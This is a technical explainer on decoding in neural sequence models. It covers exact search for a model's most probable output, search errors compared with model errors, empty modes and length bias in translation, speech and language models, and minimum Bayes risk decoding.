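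Tokenisation raises a similar difficulty, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. Koch and colleagues give the example of a vocabulary of word pieces in which "example" can be either "exam" + "ple" or "ex" + "ample". The tokeniser always produces the same split, but the model can output the other one and may score it higher. The engineer should therefore compare texts, not token sequences, when deciding whether an output is wrong. Scoring the reference only with the tokeniser's split may also understate its best score. If the reference still scores higher than the output, there is a search error, because a higher-scoring sequence exists. If it scores lower, a model error is unproven, because another split of the reference might have scored higher than the output.

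The same caution applies when the best alignment of the reference is hard to find. In one version of the segmental model, each prediction depends on all earlier segment boundaries, which rules out the standard exact method for aligning a known text.

The reference should be in the same format as the training transcripts when the model scores it. For example, the vocabulary of the 2018 recogniser includes tokens for noise, vocal noise and laughter, because some of its training transcripts mark them. Such a model learns to predict a laughter token where a speaker laughs. If the reference lacks these marks, its score may be too low, causing the test to count false model errors.

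When checking whether the output is wrong, however, the engineer needs to clean up both texts in the same way. An output that has "20" where the reference has "twenty" isn't meaningfully wrong, so step 2 should not count it as an error.

Two programs can give the same sequence slightly different scores, because computers round numbers and the order of the additions affects the rounding. A strict comparison can count such a difference as a search error or a model error. Scoring the decoder's outputs with the program that scores the references helps guard against this. The two scores for each output should agree, apart from rounding and any alignments the search dropped. The rounding differences show how large a tolerance the test needs, and a larger unexplained gap usually means that one program has left out a term or a weight. Ng counts exact ties against the scoring function, arguing that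 it should have scored the correct output strictly higher. Under the definitions used here, a tie proves neither error, so it is cleaner to report ties and near-ties separately.

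## Exact search: finding the model's true favourite

Comparing the model's scores for a reference and the decoder's output can reveal some search errors, but proving that the decoder made none requires finding the mode, the model's most probable output. Germann's integer program could find it for short sentences under a simple model. Stahlberg and Byrne published the first exact count of search errors for unrestricted neural translation in 2019. Their search is slow, but its pseudocode is only fourteen lines long.

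### Cutting the branches that cannot win

The possible outputs form a tree. Each branch adds a token, and a path ends at the end token. Depth-first search follows one path to its end, then backs up to the last fork and tries the next branch. Searching the whole tree this way would require scoring all 10⁹⁰ twenty-token outputs, as well as the longer ones.

Exact search can skip most of that work for two reasons. First, the mode scores at least as high as the output beam search returned, so that output's score is a lower bound on the mode's score. Second, each added token lowers the score, so the search can discard any partial output that falls below the bound, since none of its continuations can be the mode.

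1. Run beam search and set the bound to the score of its output.
2. Extend the current partial output by each token in the vocabulary, starting with the end token.
3. If an extension scores below the bound, cut it, along with everything that would have grown from it.
4. If a surviving extension is complete and beats the bound, store it and raise the bound to its score. If it is partial, repeat from step 2 with it.
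5. When no branches remain, the stored output is the mode. If nothing beat the bound, the beam search output was the mode all along.

In the six-output example, greedy search returned "the cat", so the bound starts at 0.24.

| Sequence | Probability | Bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.60 | 0.24 | follow |
| the cat | 0.24 | 0.24 | complete, no improvement |
| the cap | 0.21 | 0.24 | cut |
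| the cab | 0.15 | 0.24 | cut |
| a | 0.40 | 0.24 | follow |
| a cat | 0.36 | 0.24 | complete, raise the bound to 0.36 |
| a cap | 0.024 | 0.36 | cut |
| a cab | 0.016 | 0.36 | cut |

The search returns "a cat". Trying "a" before "the" would give the same answer, because the order affects only the speed. With a real vocabulary, the cuts save far more work, because cutting one first token removes every output that begins with it.

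Beam search also prunes, but it discards a partial output because others currently score higher, whereas depth-first search discards one only when it can no longer lead to the highest-scoring output. *When to Finish?* (2018), a paper on stopping rules, calls its method "optimal beam search (modulo beam size)", but that guarantee doesn't cover outputs the beam has already pruned.

The bound limits how many branches survive. Partial outputs of the same length exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and at most 1/b of them can reach a bound of b. That is at most four for a bound of 0.24 and 10,000 for a bound of 0.0001, whatever the size of the vocabulary. It therefore helps to try the end token first, because the empty output takes one step to score and sometimes raises the bound immediately.

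If the model spreads its probability thinly over long outputs, the bound is tiny and rules out almost no candidates. Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, prove that no decoder limited to querying next-token probabilities can avoid this problem in general. If the model gives every token the same probability at every step, any such decoder that guarantees the best output needs time that grows exponentially with the maximum length.

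### The modes of a neural translation system

Stahlberg and Byrne ran the search on a Transformer base model, a standard neural translation network of the time, and found the mode for all 2,169 sentences of an English-German news test set. They measured translation quality with BLEU, here on a scale from 0 to 100. BLEU is based on the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference. It takes the geometric mean of these four shares and lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference.

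| Search | BLEU | Search errors | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0.0% |
| Beam width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.0% | 51.8% |

For 51.8% of the sentences, the model's most probable output was the empty translation. A beam width of 100 took ten times as long as a width of 10 and still left search errors in 53.62% of sentences. Even this modest improvement in search lowered the BLEU score, because the translations became too short.

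Most of beam search's errors occurred on sentences whose mode was the empty translation. With a width of 10, it never returned an empty translation, so it made a search error on every one of these sentences. They account for 51.8 percentage points of its 57.7% search error rate. On the remaining sentences, it missed the mode about 12% of the time, compared with about 45% for greedy search, an advantage that is harder to see in the overall error rates.

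A beam of 10 can miss the empty output because this output is complete after one step, when it competes with partial translations only one token long. Their scores will fall further as tokens are added. If ten first tokens are each more probable than the end token, the beam prunes the empty output, even though all ten may lead to translations with lower final scores. Stahlberg and Byrne note that beam search never compares partial outputs of different lengths, and regard this as one of the main sources of search errors.

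When they repeated the experiment with three systems from an earlier translation competition, the problem appeared again. One of these systems was built on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word.

| Model | Empty modes | Search errors, beam width 10 | BLEU, beam width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer base | 51.8% | 57.7% | 30.3 |
| LSTM | 47.7% | 58.4% | 28.6 |
| SliceNet (convolutional) | 41.2% | 46.0% | 28.8 |
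| Transformer big | 25.8% | 32.1% | 31.7 |

The best system had the fewest search errors and the fewest empty modes, but its mode was still empty for a quarter of sentences. Empty modes were most common for long sentences. With the base model, the mode was empty for almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens.

### Searching at a fixed length

To rule out empty translations, Stahlberg and Byrne first required each translation to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence. The modes then clustered between 0.3 and 0.5 times the source length, so the search had mostly replaced empty translations with very short ones. They concluded that the model was generally biased towards short outputs, and that a minimum length could not correct this.

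These runs were much slower, because excluding short outputs lowers the bound. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives a Chinese-English example. The model's most probable translation of a headline about a bombing in Thailand was empty, with a log-probability of −7.91. The best twelve-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at −9.60. With these log-probabilities as bounds, the 1/b rule allows at most about 2,700 partial outputs of each length in the first case and 14,800 in the second. Yoshida and colleagues searched only up to twelve tokens and judged that exact search at realistic lengths, 30 tokens or more, would take too much computation.

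Stahlberg and Byrne needed no time limit for the unconstrained search. They stopped each constrained search if a sentence took more than a day on a single processor. Their results for the minimum length cover 73.0% of the test set, and the results below cover 48.3%. That smaller subset was evidently easier, since beam search with width 10 scored 37.0 BLEU on it and 30.3 on the full set.

| Search on the 48.3% subset | BLEU | Length relative to reference |
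|---|---|---|
| Beam width 10 | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact, any length | 27.2 | 0.74 |
| Exact, at the length of the beam output | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact, at the length of the reference | 37.9 | 1.01 |

Exact search did not improve BLEU when its output had to match the length of the beam output, so any search errors remaining at that length were too small to affect the score. Using the reference length instead raised BLEU by 0.9 points, but a real system doesn't have the reference.

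Length normalisation divides the score by the output's length. This counters the bias towards short outputs, but it also means that cutting a partial output below the bound is no longer safe, because its score can later rise above the bound. Suppose a partial output has four tokens and a total log-probability of −4.0, or −1.0 per token. If the next token has a log-probability of −0.2, the total falls to −4.2 but the score per token rises to −0.84. A fixed reward for each word causes the same problem.

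The repair relies on the fact that outputs of equal length are all divided by the same number. Within one length, normalisation leaves the ranking unchanged, and the search can work with totals as before. Stahlberg and Byrne therefore give each length k its own bound:

bound for length k = (k + 1) × (total score of the beam output) ÷ (length of the beam output + 1)

Adding one to each length prevents division by zero for the empty output. If the beam output has five tokens and a total of −6.0, its normalised score is −6.0 / 6 = −1.0. A two-token output must total at least −3.0 to match it, and an eleven-token output at least −12.0. The search can cut a partial output when its total is below the bounds for all the lengths it could still reach. It keeps the best output of each length and compares their normalised scores at the end. The search needs a maximum length, such as 1.2 times the source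 length, and the guarantee covers only outputs up to that limit.

With normalised scores, exact search reached 36.4 BLEU on the 48.3% subset, and beam search reached 36.3 with a width of either 10 or 30, so finding the true optimum no longer ruined the translations. All three results were below the 37.0 that beam search with a width of 10 achieved without normalisation. Stahlberg and Byrne took this as a sign that normalisation corrects the length without fixing the model, but a gap of 0.6 points on the easier half of a test set is weak evidence for that. The near-identical results for exact and beam search are more useful to an engineer, because they mean that a better search would barely improve the translations when scores are normalised.

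### Phrase-based translation: exact search helped

Five years earlier, exact search had given very different results on an older kind of system. Aziz, Dymetman and Specia (2014), in *Exact Decoding for Phrase-Based Statistical Machine Translation*, decoded all 3,003 sentences of a German-English test set exactly. Their system built translations from a table of phrases and used a language model that predicted each word from the previous two to four words.

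Such a model scores each word using only the few words before it, so when several partial translations cover the same source words, stopped at the same place and end in the same words, a decoder can safely keep only the best one. But keeping track of every possible ending takes too much memory. Aziz and colleagues began with an optimistic language model, which scores the words of each phrase as if the preceding words were the most favourable ones possible. Standard methods quickly find the best translation under this simplified score, and the decoder then computes that translation's true score. If the two scores are equal, the search is over, because no translation's true score exceeds its optimistic one. Otherwise, the decoder takes one more word of context into account at the points this translation passed through and searches again.

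This method lowers an upper bound until it meets a true score, whereas depth-first search raises a lower bound until nothing can beat it. It took an average of 190 rounds and 21 seconds per sentence with three-word sequences, and 555 rounds and 106 seconds with five-word sequences. Letting phrases move up to six words instead of four increased the time for the three-word system from 21 seconds to 162.

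With the modes in hand, Aziz and colleagues counted the search errors of two standard decoders. One was beam search and the other was cube pruning, a faster variant that generates only the most promising extensions. These are the results with the five-word language model:

| Beam size | Beam search errors, of 3,003 | Cube pruning errors, of 3,003 | BLEU with cube pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,475 | 2,377 | 20.69 |
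| 100 | 112 | 1,126 | 21.76 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 167 | 21.91 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 7 | 21.93 |
| Exact search | 0 | 0 | 21.93 |

(The beam sizes are not comparable with those of neural decoders, because a phrase-based decoder keeps a separate beam for each group of similar partial translations.)

With a beam of 10, cube pruning missed the mode for 79% of sentences. Eliminating all these search errors raised BLEU by 1.24 points. A beam of 1,000 achieved nearly all of that gain, even though 167 errors remained.

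So exact search gave the best BLEU in one system and the worst in another, partly because of how Aziz and colleagues built their score. It included a penalty or reward for each word, and they tuned its weights using cube pruning with a beam of 5,000, which makes very few search errors. In effect, they chose a score whose near-optimal outputs were good translations. The neural system's score was the log-probability alone, with no tuned term for length. Like Germann's decoder, the search Aziz and colleagues used is exact only within limits. It finds the best way of assembling a translation from phrases, given a fixed limit on how far phrases may move.

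### Why speech studies count under 1% and translation studies over 50%

Zeyer and colleagues, using a beam of 32, counted search errors on at most 0.26% of recordings in any LibriSpeech set. Koch and colleagues, whose denoising language model corrects a recogniser's transcripts, counted at most 0.14% with a beam of 64. Stahlberg and Byrne found 53.62% with a beam of 100, so by these numbers speech decoders appear to search hundreds of times better.

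Most of the conflict comes from different definitions of a search error. The speech studies counted an error only if the reference scored higher than the output, while Stahlberg and Byrne counted one if any sequence did. Suppose a translation scores −10, its reference −14 and the empty output −8. This is a search error only under Stahlberg and Byrne's definition, because the translation scores higher than the reference but lower than the empty output. Sentences whose highest-scoring output is empty will usually follow this pattern, since beam search outputs tend to outscore human references in neural translation. Under the speech studies' definition, the 2019 system would probably have had a low search error rate too.

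The task matters too, even when the definition stays the same. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) used exact search on four translation models and one model that corrects grammatical errors, all Transformers of the same size.

| Study | Task | Beam width | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
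| Zeyer and colleagues | speech, harder test set | 32 | reference outscores output | 0.20% |
| Koch and colleagues | speech, harder test set | 64 | reference outscores output | 0.07% |
| Stahlberg and Byrne | translation | 100 | mode outscores output | 53.62% |
| Stahlberg and colleagues | translation | 500 | mode outscores output | over 20% |
| Stahlberg and colleagues | grammar correction | above 10 | mode outscores output | 0% |

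A sentence has many acceptable translations but usually only a few acceptable corrections, so a correction model can concentrate its probability on a handful of outputs. This also means that exact search needs fewer model runs for correction than for translation. Within 1,000 runs, the search had found and verified the mode for nearly all the grammar sentences but only about half of the translation sentences. Some translations needed 100,000 runs or more.

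In speech recognition, as in grammar correction, the input largely determines the output. The strict error rate may therefore be low, but it is unknown because neither speech study ran an exact search. Koch and colleagues take their low counts to suggest that their methods are quite effective at finding the most probable output, but the counts alone can't support that. On the harder test set, the reference was not the highest-scoring sequence for 40.12% of recordings, and in those cases the decoder could have missed a better-scoring transcript without adding to the count. Their comparison of beam widths is more reassuring, because the WER barely changed, from 4.49% with a beam of 8 to 4.46% with 64 and 4.44% with 128. But the WER could be this stable even if every one of those beams pruned the most probable output.

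Depth-first search could in principle give the strict rate for a plain left-to-right model. It would not work unchanged for a decoder that subtracts part of a log-probability, as Berger and colleagues' transducer does, because subtracting a negative number can raise the score as the output grows.

Another check takes much less computation and needs neither exact search nor a reference. The score of the empty output is the log-probability of the end token at the first step, which the decoder already computes. If it exceeds the score of the returned output, the decoder has made a search error. On the 2019 translation system, this comparison would have detected at least 51.8 of the 57.7 percentage points of search errors.

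### Exact and bounded search on large language models

Yoshida and colleagues applied the depth-first search to language models with seven billion parameters, more than twenty times the size of their translation model. Memory was the main obstacle. A Transformer avoids repeating work by storing intermediate results for every earlier token, so a search that keeps a full copy at every depth needs memory that grows with the square of the depth. Some of these searches went hundreds of tokens deep. Most points on a path never need a second branch, so they stored only the newest token's data at each point and rebuilt the full record when the search returned to open another branch. This allowed the models to fit on a single graphics processor.

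Researchers gave 1,000 instructions to LLaMA, a general language model, and to Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it trained to follow instructions. The mode, or most probable reply, was empty for 70.7% of the instructions with LLaMA, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco.

Those empty replies help to explain why the search could finish. The empty reply had a typical probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ under LLaMA, which caps the number of surviving partial outputs at about 9,000 for each length. Under Guanaco, the typical probability was 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, which raises the cap to 400,000. The search is therefore harder for a model that rarely favours an empty reply, unless another output has a high probability.

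Later work on language models has mostly used the same pruning idea for other purposes. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) applies depth-first search to ARC, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. Its search keeps the threshold fixed and collects every answer whose probability is above it. At a threshold of 10%, for example, there can be at most ten such answers. The most probable answer found is the mode, unless the search finds none, in which case the mode must lie below the threshold. This suits tasks where a correct answer is likely to have a substantial probability, but the probability of a long open-ended reply is far below 10%.

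*BEAVER* (2025) computes the total probability that a model's response will satisfy a given rule. It repeatedly takes the most probable unresolved response, complete or partial, and either checks it against the rule or extends it by every possible token. Each step gives guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the total, so a user can stop at any time. The method also finds the mode, though that is not its purpose. The first complete response it selects must be the mode, because no remaining response is more probable and extending a partial one cannot raise its probability.

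Beam search can also give a guaranteed lower limit on a total probability. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* adds up the probabilities of the near-copies of a training text that its beam search finds. Any near-copies missed because of pruning could only increase the sum. The same argument doesn't work for the mode, because a single pruned output could be more probable than every output the search found.

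None of these works reports how often an ordinary decoder misses a large language model's mode. *Reflection-Window Decoding* (2025) studies a similar question, but it treats the highest-scoring sequence as too computationally demanding to find for modern models and uses beam search as a stand-in. It checks how often greedy search scores at least as well as beam search. When greedy search scores lower, it has made a search error. When the two tie, both may have missed the mode, so the test gives only a minimum error rate for greedy search and no error rate for beam search.

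## When the highest-scoring output is a bad one

Beam search tries to find the mode, the model's highest-scoring output, and both definitions of error assume that this is the right goal. But exact search showed that Stahlberg and Byrne's translation model scored the empty translation highest for about half of the sentences, and that beam search produced usable translations only because it missed those modes. Many researchers concluded that the model was defective. Others argued that the model was reasonable and that returning its single most probable output was the wrong way to use it. The dispute matters in practice because a defective model needs better training, while engineers can replace a bad rule for choosing outputs without changing the model.

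### Wider beams, shorter transcripts

The most commonly cited defect is length bias, where the model scores outputs that are too short above correct ones. A narrow beam hides this by pruning short outputs early, but a wide beam keeps them, and some end up outscoring the full-length outputs. Output quality then falls as the search improves, an effect known as the beam search curse.

In *Robust Beam Search for Encoder-Decoder Attention Based Speech Recognition without Length Bias*, Zhou, Schlüter and Ney (2020) widened the beam of a speech recogniser to 5,000. Zeyer and colleagues had stopped at 32, where widening still helped slightly. These are the results on the harder LibriSpeech development set, whose reference transcripts average 17.8 words:

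| Score | Beam width | Deletions | Insertions | Average length | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64 | 1,300 | 600 | 17.5 | 11.1% |
| Plain | 5,000 | 13,500 | 300 | 13.2 | 32.0% |
| Length-normalised, with end threshold | 64 | 200 | 600 | 17.9 | 7.5% |
| Length-normalised, with end threshold | 5,000 | 200 | 4,600 | 19.3 | 15.7% |
| Re-estimated | 64 | 200 | 500 | 17.8 | 7.2% |
| Re-estimated | 5,000 | 300 | 500 | 17.8 | 7.2% |

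With the plain score, the wider beam produced ten times as many deletions. The usual remedies, length normalisation and a threshold on the end token, work at a width of 64, but at 5,000 the bias reverses and the decoder inserts words. For one recording, the narrower beam correctly returned "Glorious London", with a total score of −10.55, or −3.52 per token. The wider beam returned "Zarathustra" followed by "de l'oiseau" four times. Its total was far lower, at −111.39, but because the output was so long, its score per token was higher, at −3.28.

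The re-estimated score compares a finished transcript with everything else in the beam at the same length. A transcript that ends too early holds only a small share of the beam's probability, so it gets a low score. Zhou and colleagues call this a model modification, but it relies on pruning, because with an unlimited beam the re-estimated score equals the plain one. They acknowledge that length bias may return in an extremely large beam.

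In translation, quality starts to fall at much smaller beam widths. Stahlberg and colleagues got their best BLEU at a width of 4, and it dropped dramatically at large widths. The effect varies by language. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports that roughly half of the languages tested benefited from a width of 7. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes widths of 2 to 5 as usually sufficient.

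### Proposed causes of length bias

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, review the explanations that translation researchers had offered. (MAP, for maximum a posteriori, decoding is the usual name for returning the mode.)

One explanation is per-token normalisation. At each step the probabilities of all next tokens add up to 1, so a partial output can only divide its probability among its continuations. Some researchers linked this to label bias, a known fault of certain older sequence models. Eikema and Aziz reply that label bias arises when a model must commit to output before it has the whole input, as in simultaneous translation, whereas a standard translation model has the entire source sentence at every step. The chain rule supports their argument, because any distribution over complete outputs can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, so normalising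 at each step doesn't by itself force short outputs to score too high.

The training objective may be another cause. Training raises the probability of each reference token given the reference tokens before it, but never compares the total score of the reference with that of a whole alternative, such as the empty output. The model is also never trained to continue from its own mistakes, a problem known as exposure bias.

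Label smoothing, a common addition to training, can make an empty output score higher than a full translation. It lowers the reference token's target probability from 1 to about 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the vocabulary. Yoshida (2023) notes in a doctoral thesis, *Making the Most of your Model*, that one Chinese-English model was trained this way. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the end token has a target of at least 0.1/32,000 at every position, including the first. A model that matched its targets exactly would therefore give the empty output a log-probability of at least −12.7. A nineteen-token translation would score below that if each token had a probability of 0.5. But label smoothing can't fully explain why high-scoring outputs are bad, because Stahlberg and colleagues trained without it and still found that wide beams harmed translation.

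Noisy training data can also cause a bad output to score highest. Some training pairs contain a copy of the source sentence where the translation should be. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* reports that adding 1% such copies to the training data could lower BLEU by 3.3 points at a beam width of 20. With 10% copies, every search method except greedy search lost more than half its accuracy.

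### The case against returning the mode

Eikema and Aziz argue that these explanations all assume, without examining it, that the mode is the obvious thing to return. They begin instead with how to judge a probabilistic model. The mode is one outcome among an enormous number and need not resemble the rest. Yoshida gives the example of tossing a coin 100 times when it lands heads 60% of the time. The number of heads will almost certainly be between 50 and 70, yet the most probable single sequence is 100 heads in a row. Likewise, an empty mode doesn't show that a model underestimates the average length of translations. Checking that requires drawing samples from the model and comparing them with the data.

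Eikema and Aziz sampled translations from models that translated between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. On held-out sentences from the training data, the samples were reasonably close to human translations in length, word choice and word order. Beam search outputs usually differed more from the human translations and were shorter. The samples' similarity to human translations is evidence against a general bias towards short outputs in these models. It is weaker evidence that the models translate well, since a sample can have the right length and plausible word pairs but the wrong meaning.

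To measure how thinly the models spread their probability, they then drew 1,000 samples for each sentence and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations among them. The ranges below cover the language pairs.

| | Held-out training data | German test sets | Sinhala and Nepali test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability covered by the samples | 16.4–57.8% | 6.9–9.1% | 0.2–0.9% |
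| Sentences where the samples included the beam search output | 54.3–92.2% | 44.3–49.3% | 4.8–8.4% |
| Sentences where all 1,000 samples differed | 3.3–37.0% | 41.5–46.7% | 52.1–87.3% |

The empty translation appeared at least once among the 1,000 samples for between 2.8% and 33.3% of test sentences, depending on the language pair. For those sentences, it made up only about 1.2 of the 1,000 samples on average, so it can be the mode and still be rare.

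From this, Eikema and Aziz conclude that the mode is "essentially arbitrary" and that the decision rule is at least partly responsible for bad outputs. But the mode's rarity is weak evidence that it is arbitrary, because when a model spreads its probability thinly, every output is rare, including the good ones. Beam search outputs were often rare too, yet on average they scored at least as well as a random sample for every language pair. The measurements do show that returning only the mode discards nearly everything the model has learned about the other possible translations.

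### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

The rule that Eikema and Aziz recommend, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, takes those other translations into account. It starts from a measure u(y, h) of how good an output h would be if y were the correct one, and returns the output with the best average:

y* = argmax over h of Σ P(y | x) · u(y, h), summed over all outputs y

A real system can't sum over all outputs, so Eikema and Aziz draw S samples and use them both as the candidates and as stand-ins for the reference:

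y* = argmax over the samples h of (1/S) · Σ u(y⁽ˢ⁾, h), summed over the samples y⁽ˢ⁾

An empty translation among the samples does little harm, because it resembles none of the others and gets a low average score. If u is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the first formula returns the mode, so the mode is the right choice when only a perfect output is useful.

In the six-output example, partly correct outputs also have value, so the rule minimises the expected number of wrong words. For "the cat", the first word is right with probability 0.60 and the second with probability 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60, which gives an expected 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 wrong words.

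| Output | Probability | Expected wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| a cat | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| the cat | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| the cap | 0.21 | 1.17 |
| the cab | 0.15 | 1.23 |
| a cap | 0.024 | 1.37 |
| a cab | 0.016 | 1.43 |

Suppose these probabilities are exactly right, so that among many recordings that sound like this one, 36% of the speakers said "a cat", 24% said "the cat" and so on. Nobody could improve the model without more information, such as a clearer recording. It would still make a model error on 64% of the recordings, because on those the reference is not the mode. Always returning the mode would get 36% of the transcripts entirely right. Always returning "the cat" would get only 24% entirely right but make a fifth fewer word errors. Greedy search made a search error by returning "the cat", but that output has the lowest expected WER.

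Mangu, Brill and Stolcke (2000) pointed out in *Finding consensus in speech recognition* that even with optimal models, the most probable transcript need not minimise word error rate. In their example, the most probable transcript was "I do inside", with a probability of 0.16, against 0.11 for "by doing fine". But "by", "doing" and "fine" also occurred in other candidates, so "by doing fine" had 1.22 expected correct words and "I do inside" only 0.79. The speaker had said "I'm doing fine", so "I do inside" had three wrong words and "by doing fine" had one.

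Eikema and Aziz tested MBR for translation with 30 samples per sentence. They scored the results with METEOR, which measures overlap with a reference and, unlike BLEU, works on single sentences.

| Sentences | Beam search | Average sample | MBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, held-out | 23.1 | 18.6 | 22.7 |
| German, test | 37.1 | 23.6 | 34.4 |
| Sinhala and Nepali, held-out | 32.6 | 29.5 | 34.0 |
| Sinhala and Nepali, test | 24.3 | 21.8 | 26.0 |

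Eikema and Aziz describe MBR as consistently better than beam search for Sinhala and Nepali. Its average scores were higher, but on the test sentences it did slightly worse than beam search when translating into English, with 16.6 against 17.2 from Nepali and 17.7 against 18.4 from Sinhala. MBR also had an advantage because METEOR was both the measure u and the final score. The experiment shows only that a few dozen samples contain enough information to compete with beam search, not that MBR is a better translation system.

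Choosing among samples limits MBR to outputs that the model happened to produce. To avoid this limit in language models, *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) maps the responses to a structure that suits the task, where one can often compute the best answer directly. The paper reports better results than MBR on the raw text.

### How a perfect model can have a bad mode

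Yoshida agrees that one should judge a model by its samples, but thinks searching for probable outputs is still worthwhile. Yoshida argues that when a model's most probable output is bad, the training data can contain an identifiable cause, and a decoder can search for probable outputs that this cause doesn't affect.

A bad output can score highest because noise in the training data takes far fewer forms than good outputs do. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a fraction ε of the training examples instead contain one of ten bad outputs, each equally common. A perfectly trained model gives each good abstract a probability of (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰ and each bad output ε/10. Yoshida and colleagues calculate that the bad outputs become the most probable once ε exceeds about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. For a short sentence with twenty good translations, the noise would have to affect more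 than a third of the examples. Sampling from the model would return a bad output only as often as bad outputs occur in the training data.

Yoshida found noise of this kind in Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings that many researchers use to train translation models. Of its 1.9 million German-English pairs, 0.39%, or about 1 in 256, match a German text with an empty English one. If the same rate applied to every sentence, the empty translation would be the mode of the data for any sentence with at least 256 equally likely translations. Eight independent two-way choices of wording are enough to produce that many. Filtering out the empty pairs might not solve the problem, because some of the other translations break off early. One translates a whole clause as "And", and a model could learn from such pairs that a text may end anywhere.

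This explanation also fits the finding that the mode is empty more often for longer source sentences. Yoshida and colleagues found that the probability of the empty translation fell as the source sentence grew longer, as it should, but only moderately. The number of acceptable translations grows exponentially with length, so the probability of each acceptable translation falls faster than that of the empty one.

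Another of their examples shows why a mode with very little probability can still be good. Each word in a set of flawless 100-word stories is misspelled with probability 1/10. A sample from a perfect model of the resulting text contains ten misspellings on average, and only about one sample in 38,000 contains none, but the mode has no misspellings. Yoshida adds that MBR would not reliably remove the misspellings, since its candidates are samples that contain them too.

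The proposed remedy is to search for the mode among outputs that don't have the known fault:

y* = argmax over y of P(y | x, A(y) = a)

Yoshida and colleagues ran exact searches at fixed lengths of up to twelve tokens. The highest-scoring output at each length was nearly always fluent and relevant, provided that the length allowed for a sentence.

For longer outputs, beam search can be combined with a small classifier that estimates from each partial output how likely the finished text is to have a required attribute, such as a given length. The decoder adds the logarithm of that estimate to the score. In a translation experiment, this method was compared with ordinary beam search that blocked the end token until the required length. With a beam of 5 and the reference's length as the target, the classifier led to a more probable translation in 62.5% of cases and a less probable one in 26.4%.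 It also raised BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, from 59.9 to 63.9, while BLEU barely changed. A working system would have to predict the length, since it would have no reference translation.

Yoshida and colleagues also tried the method on LLaMA, with a classifier trained on a separate model's ratings of whole replies. Human raters preferred the new replies in 55.0% of cases and ordinary beam search's replies in 30.5%. This is weaker support for the claim that the highest-scoring outputs are good once the bad ones are excluded, because a classifier trained on quality ratings does more than exclude a known fault. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

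### Ambiguous tasks and scarce data

If bad modes arise when many good outputs share the probability, they should be rare in tasks with only one right answer. Stahlberg and colleagues compared translation with grammar correction. They measured ambiguity as the average number of edits between two human references for the same input, divided by the average reference length. For example, if two ten-word references are four edits apart, the ambiguity is 0.4. Translation was much more ambiguous than grammar correction.

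Wide beams made translations worse, but the quality of corrections levelled off at a beam width of about 10. On average, the correction model gave 40% of its probability to a single output, whereas even the 1,000 outputs of a very wide beam seldom held half of the translation model's probability. Within translation, the more ambiguous a sentence was, the less probability its 100 best translations held, with a rank correlation of −0.53. Ambiguity correlated more weakly with greedy search errors, at 0.24.

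Morphological inflection is even less ambiguous. The system receives a dictionary form and a grammatical description, such as German "Bruder" (brother) with "genitive plural", and spells out the inflected word, "Brüder". *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) ran exact search for 90 languages on a Transformer and on a neural version of the hidden Markov model, an older type of sequence model.

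| Model | Greedy search errors | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, exact | Empty modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.68% | 90.34% | 90.37% | 0% |
| Hidden Markov model | 6.20% | 86.03% | 85.60% | 2.03% |

The Transformer's mode was never empty, and exact search did no harm, so neural sequence models don't always have bad modes. Ambiguity alone doesn't easily explain the hidden Markov model's results. Its mode was empty 8.65% of the time for languages with fewer than 1,000 training examples, compared with 0.0002% for languages with at least 10,000. For Zarma, which had 56 examples, it was empty 81.25% of the time. Inflecting a Zarma word is no more ambiguous than inflecting a German one, so the cause here is probably a poorly trained model. Forster and colleagues say they can't tell from their results whether ambiguity or a shortage of data explains the empty modes in translation.

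### Probable answers from language models

The modes of instruction-following models fit the same pattern. Yoshida and colleagues report that most of LLaMA's non-empty modes were replies to factual questions with a single answer. In LLaMA's two instruction-trained versions, open-ended requests tended to have empty modes. LLaMA's mode also often repeated the prompt, and Alpaca's was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 of 1,000 instructions.

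Researchers have more recently studied whether answers improve as decoding moves towards the mode. One way to move gradually is to raise the probability of every complete output to a power α and rescale the results to sum to 1. With α = 4, the probability of "a cat" in the six-output example rises from 0.36 to 0.74, and it approaches 1 as α grows. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed sampling from this sharpened distribution to improve reasoning without further training.

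Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that the usual methods don't sample from the sharpened distribution at realistic computing budgets. They behave like searches for probable sequences, and a simple procedure that periodically keeps the most probable partial answers recovers most of their gains. Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the sharpened distribution more closely. Ordinary low-temperature sampling sharpens each next-token choice separately, and the trained models beat it only when the original model already suited the task.

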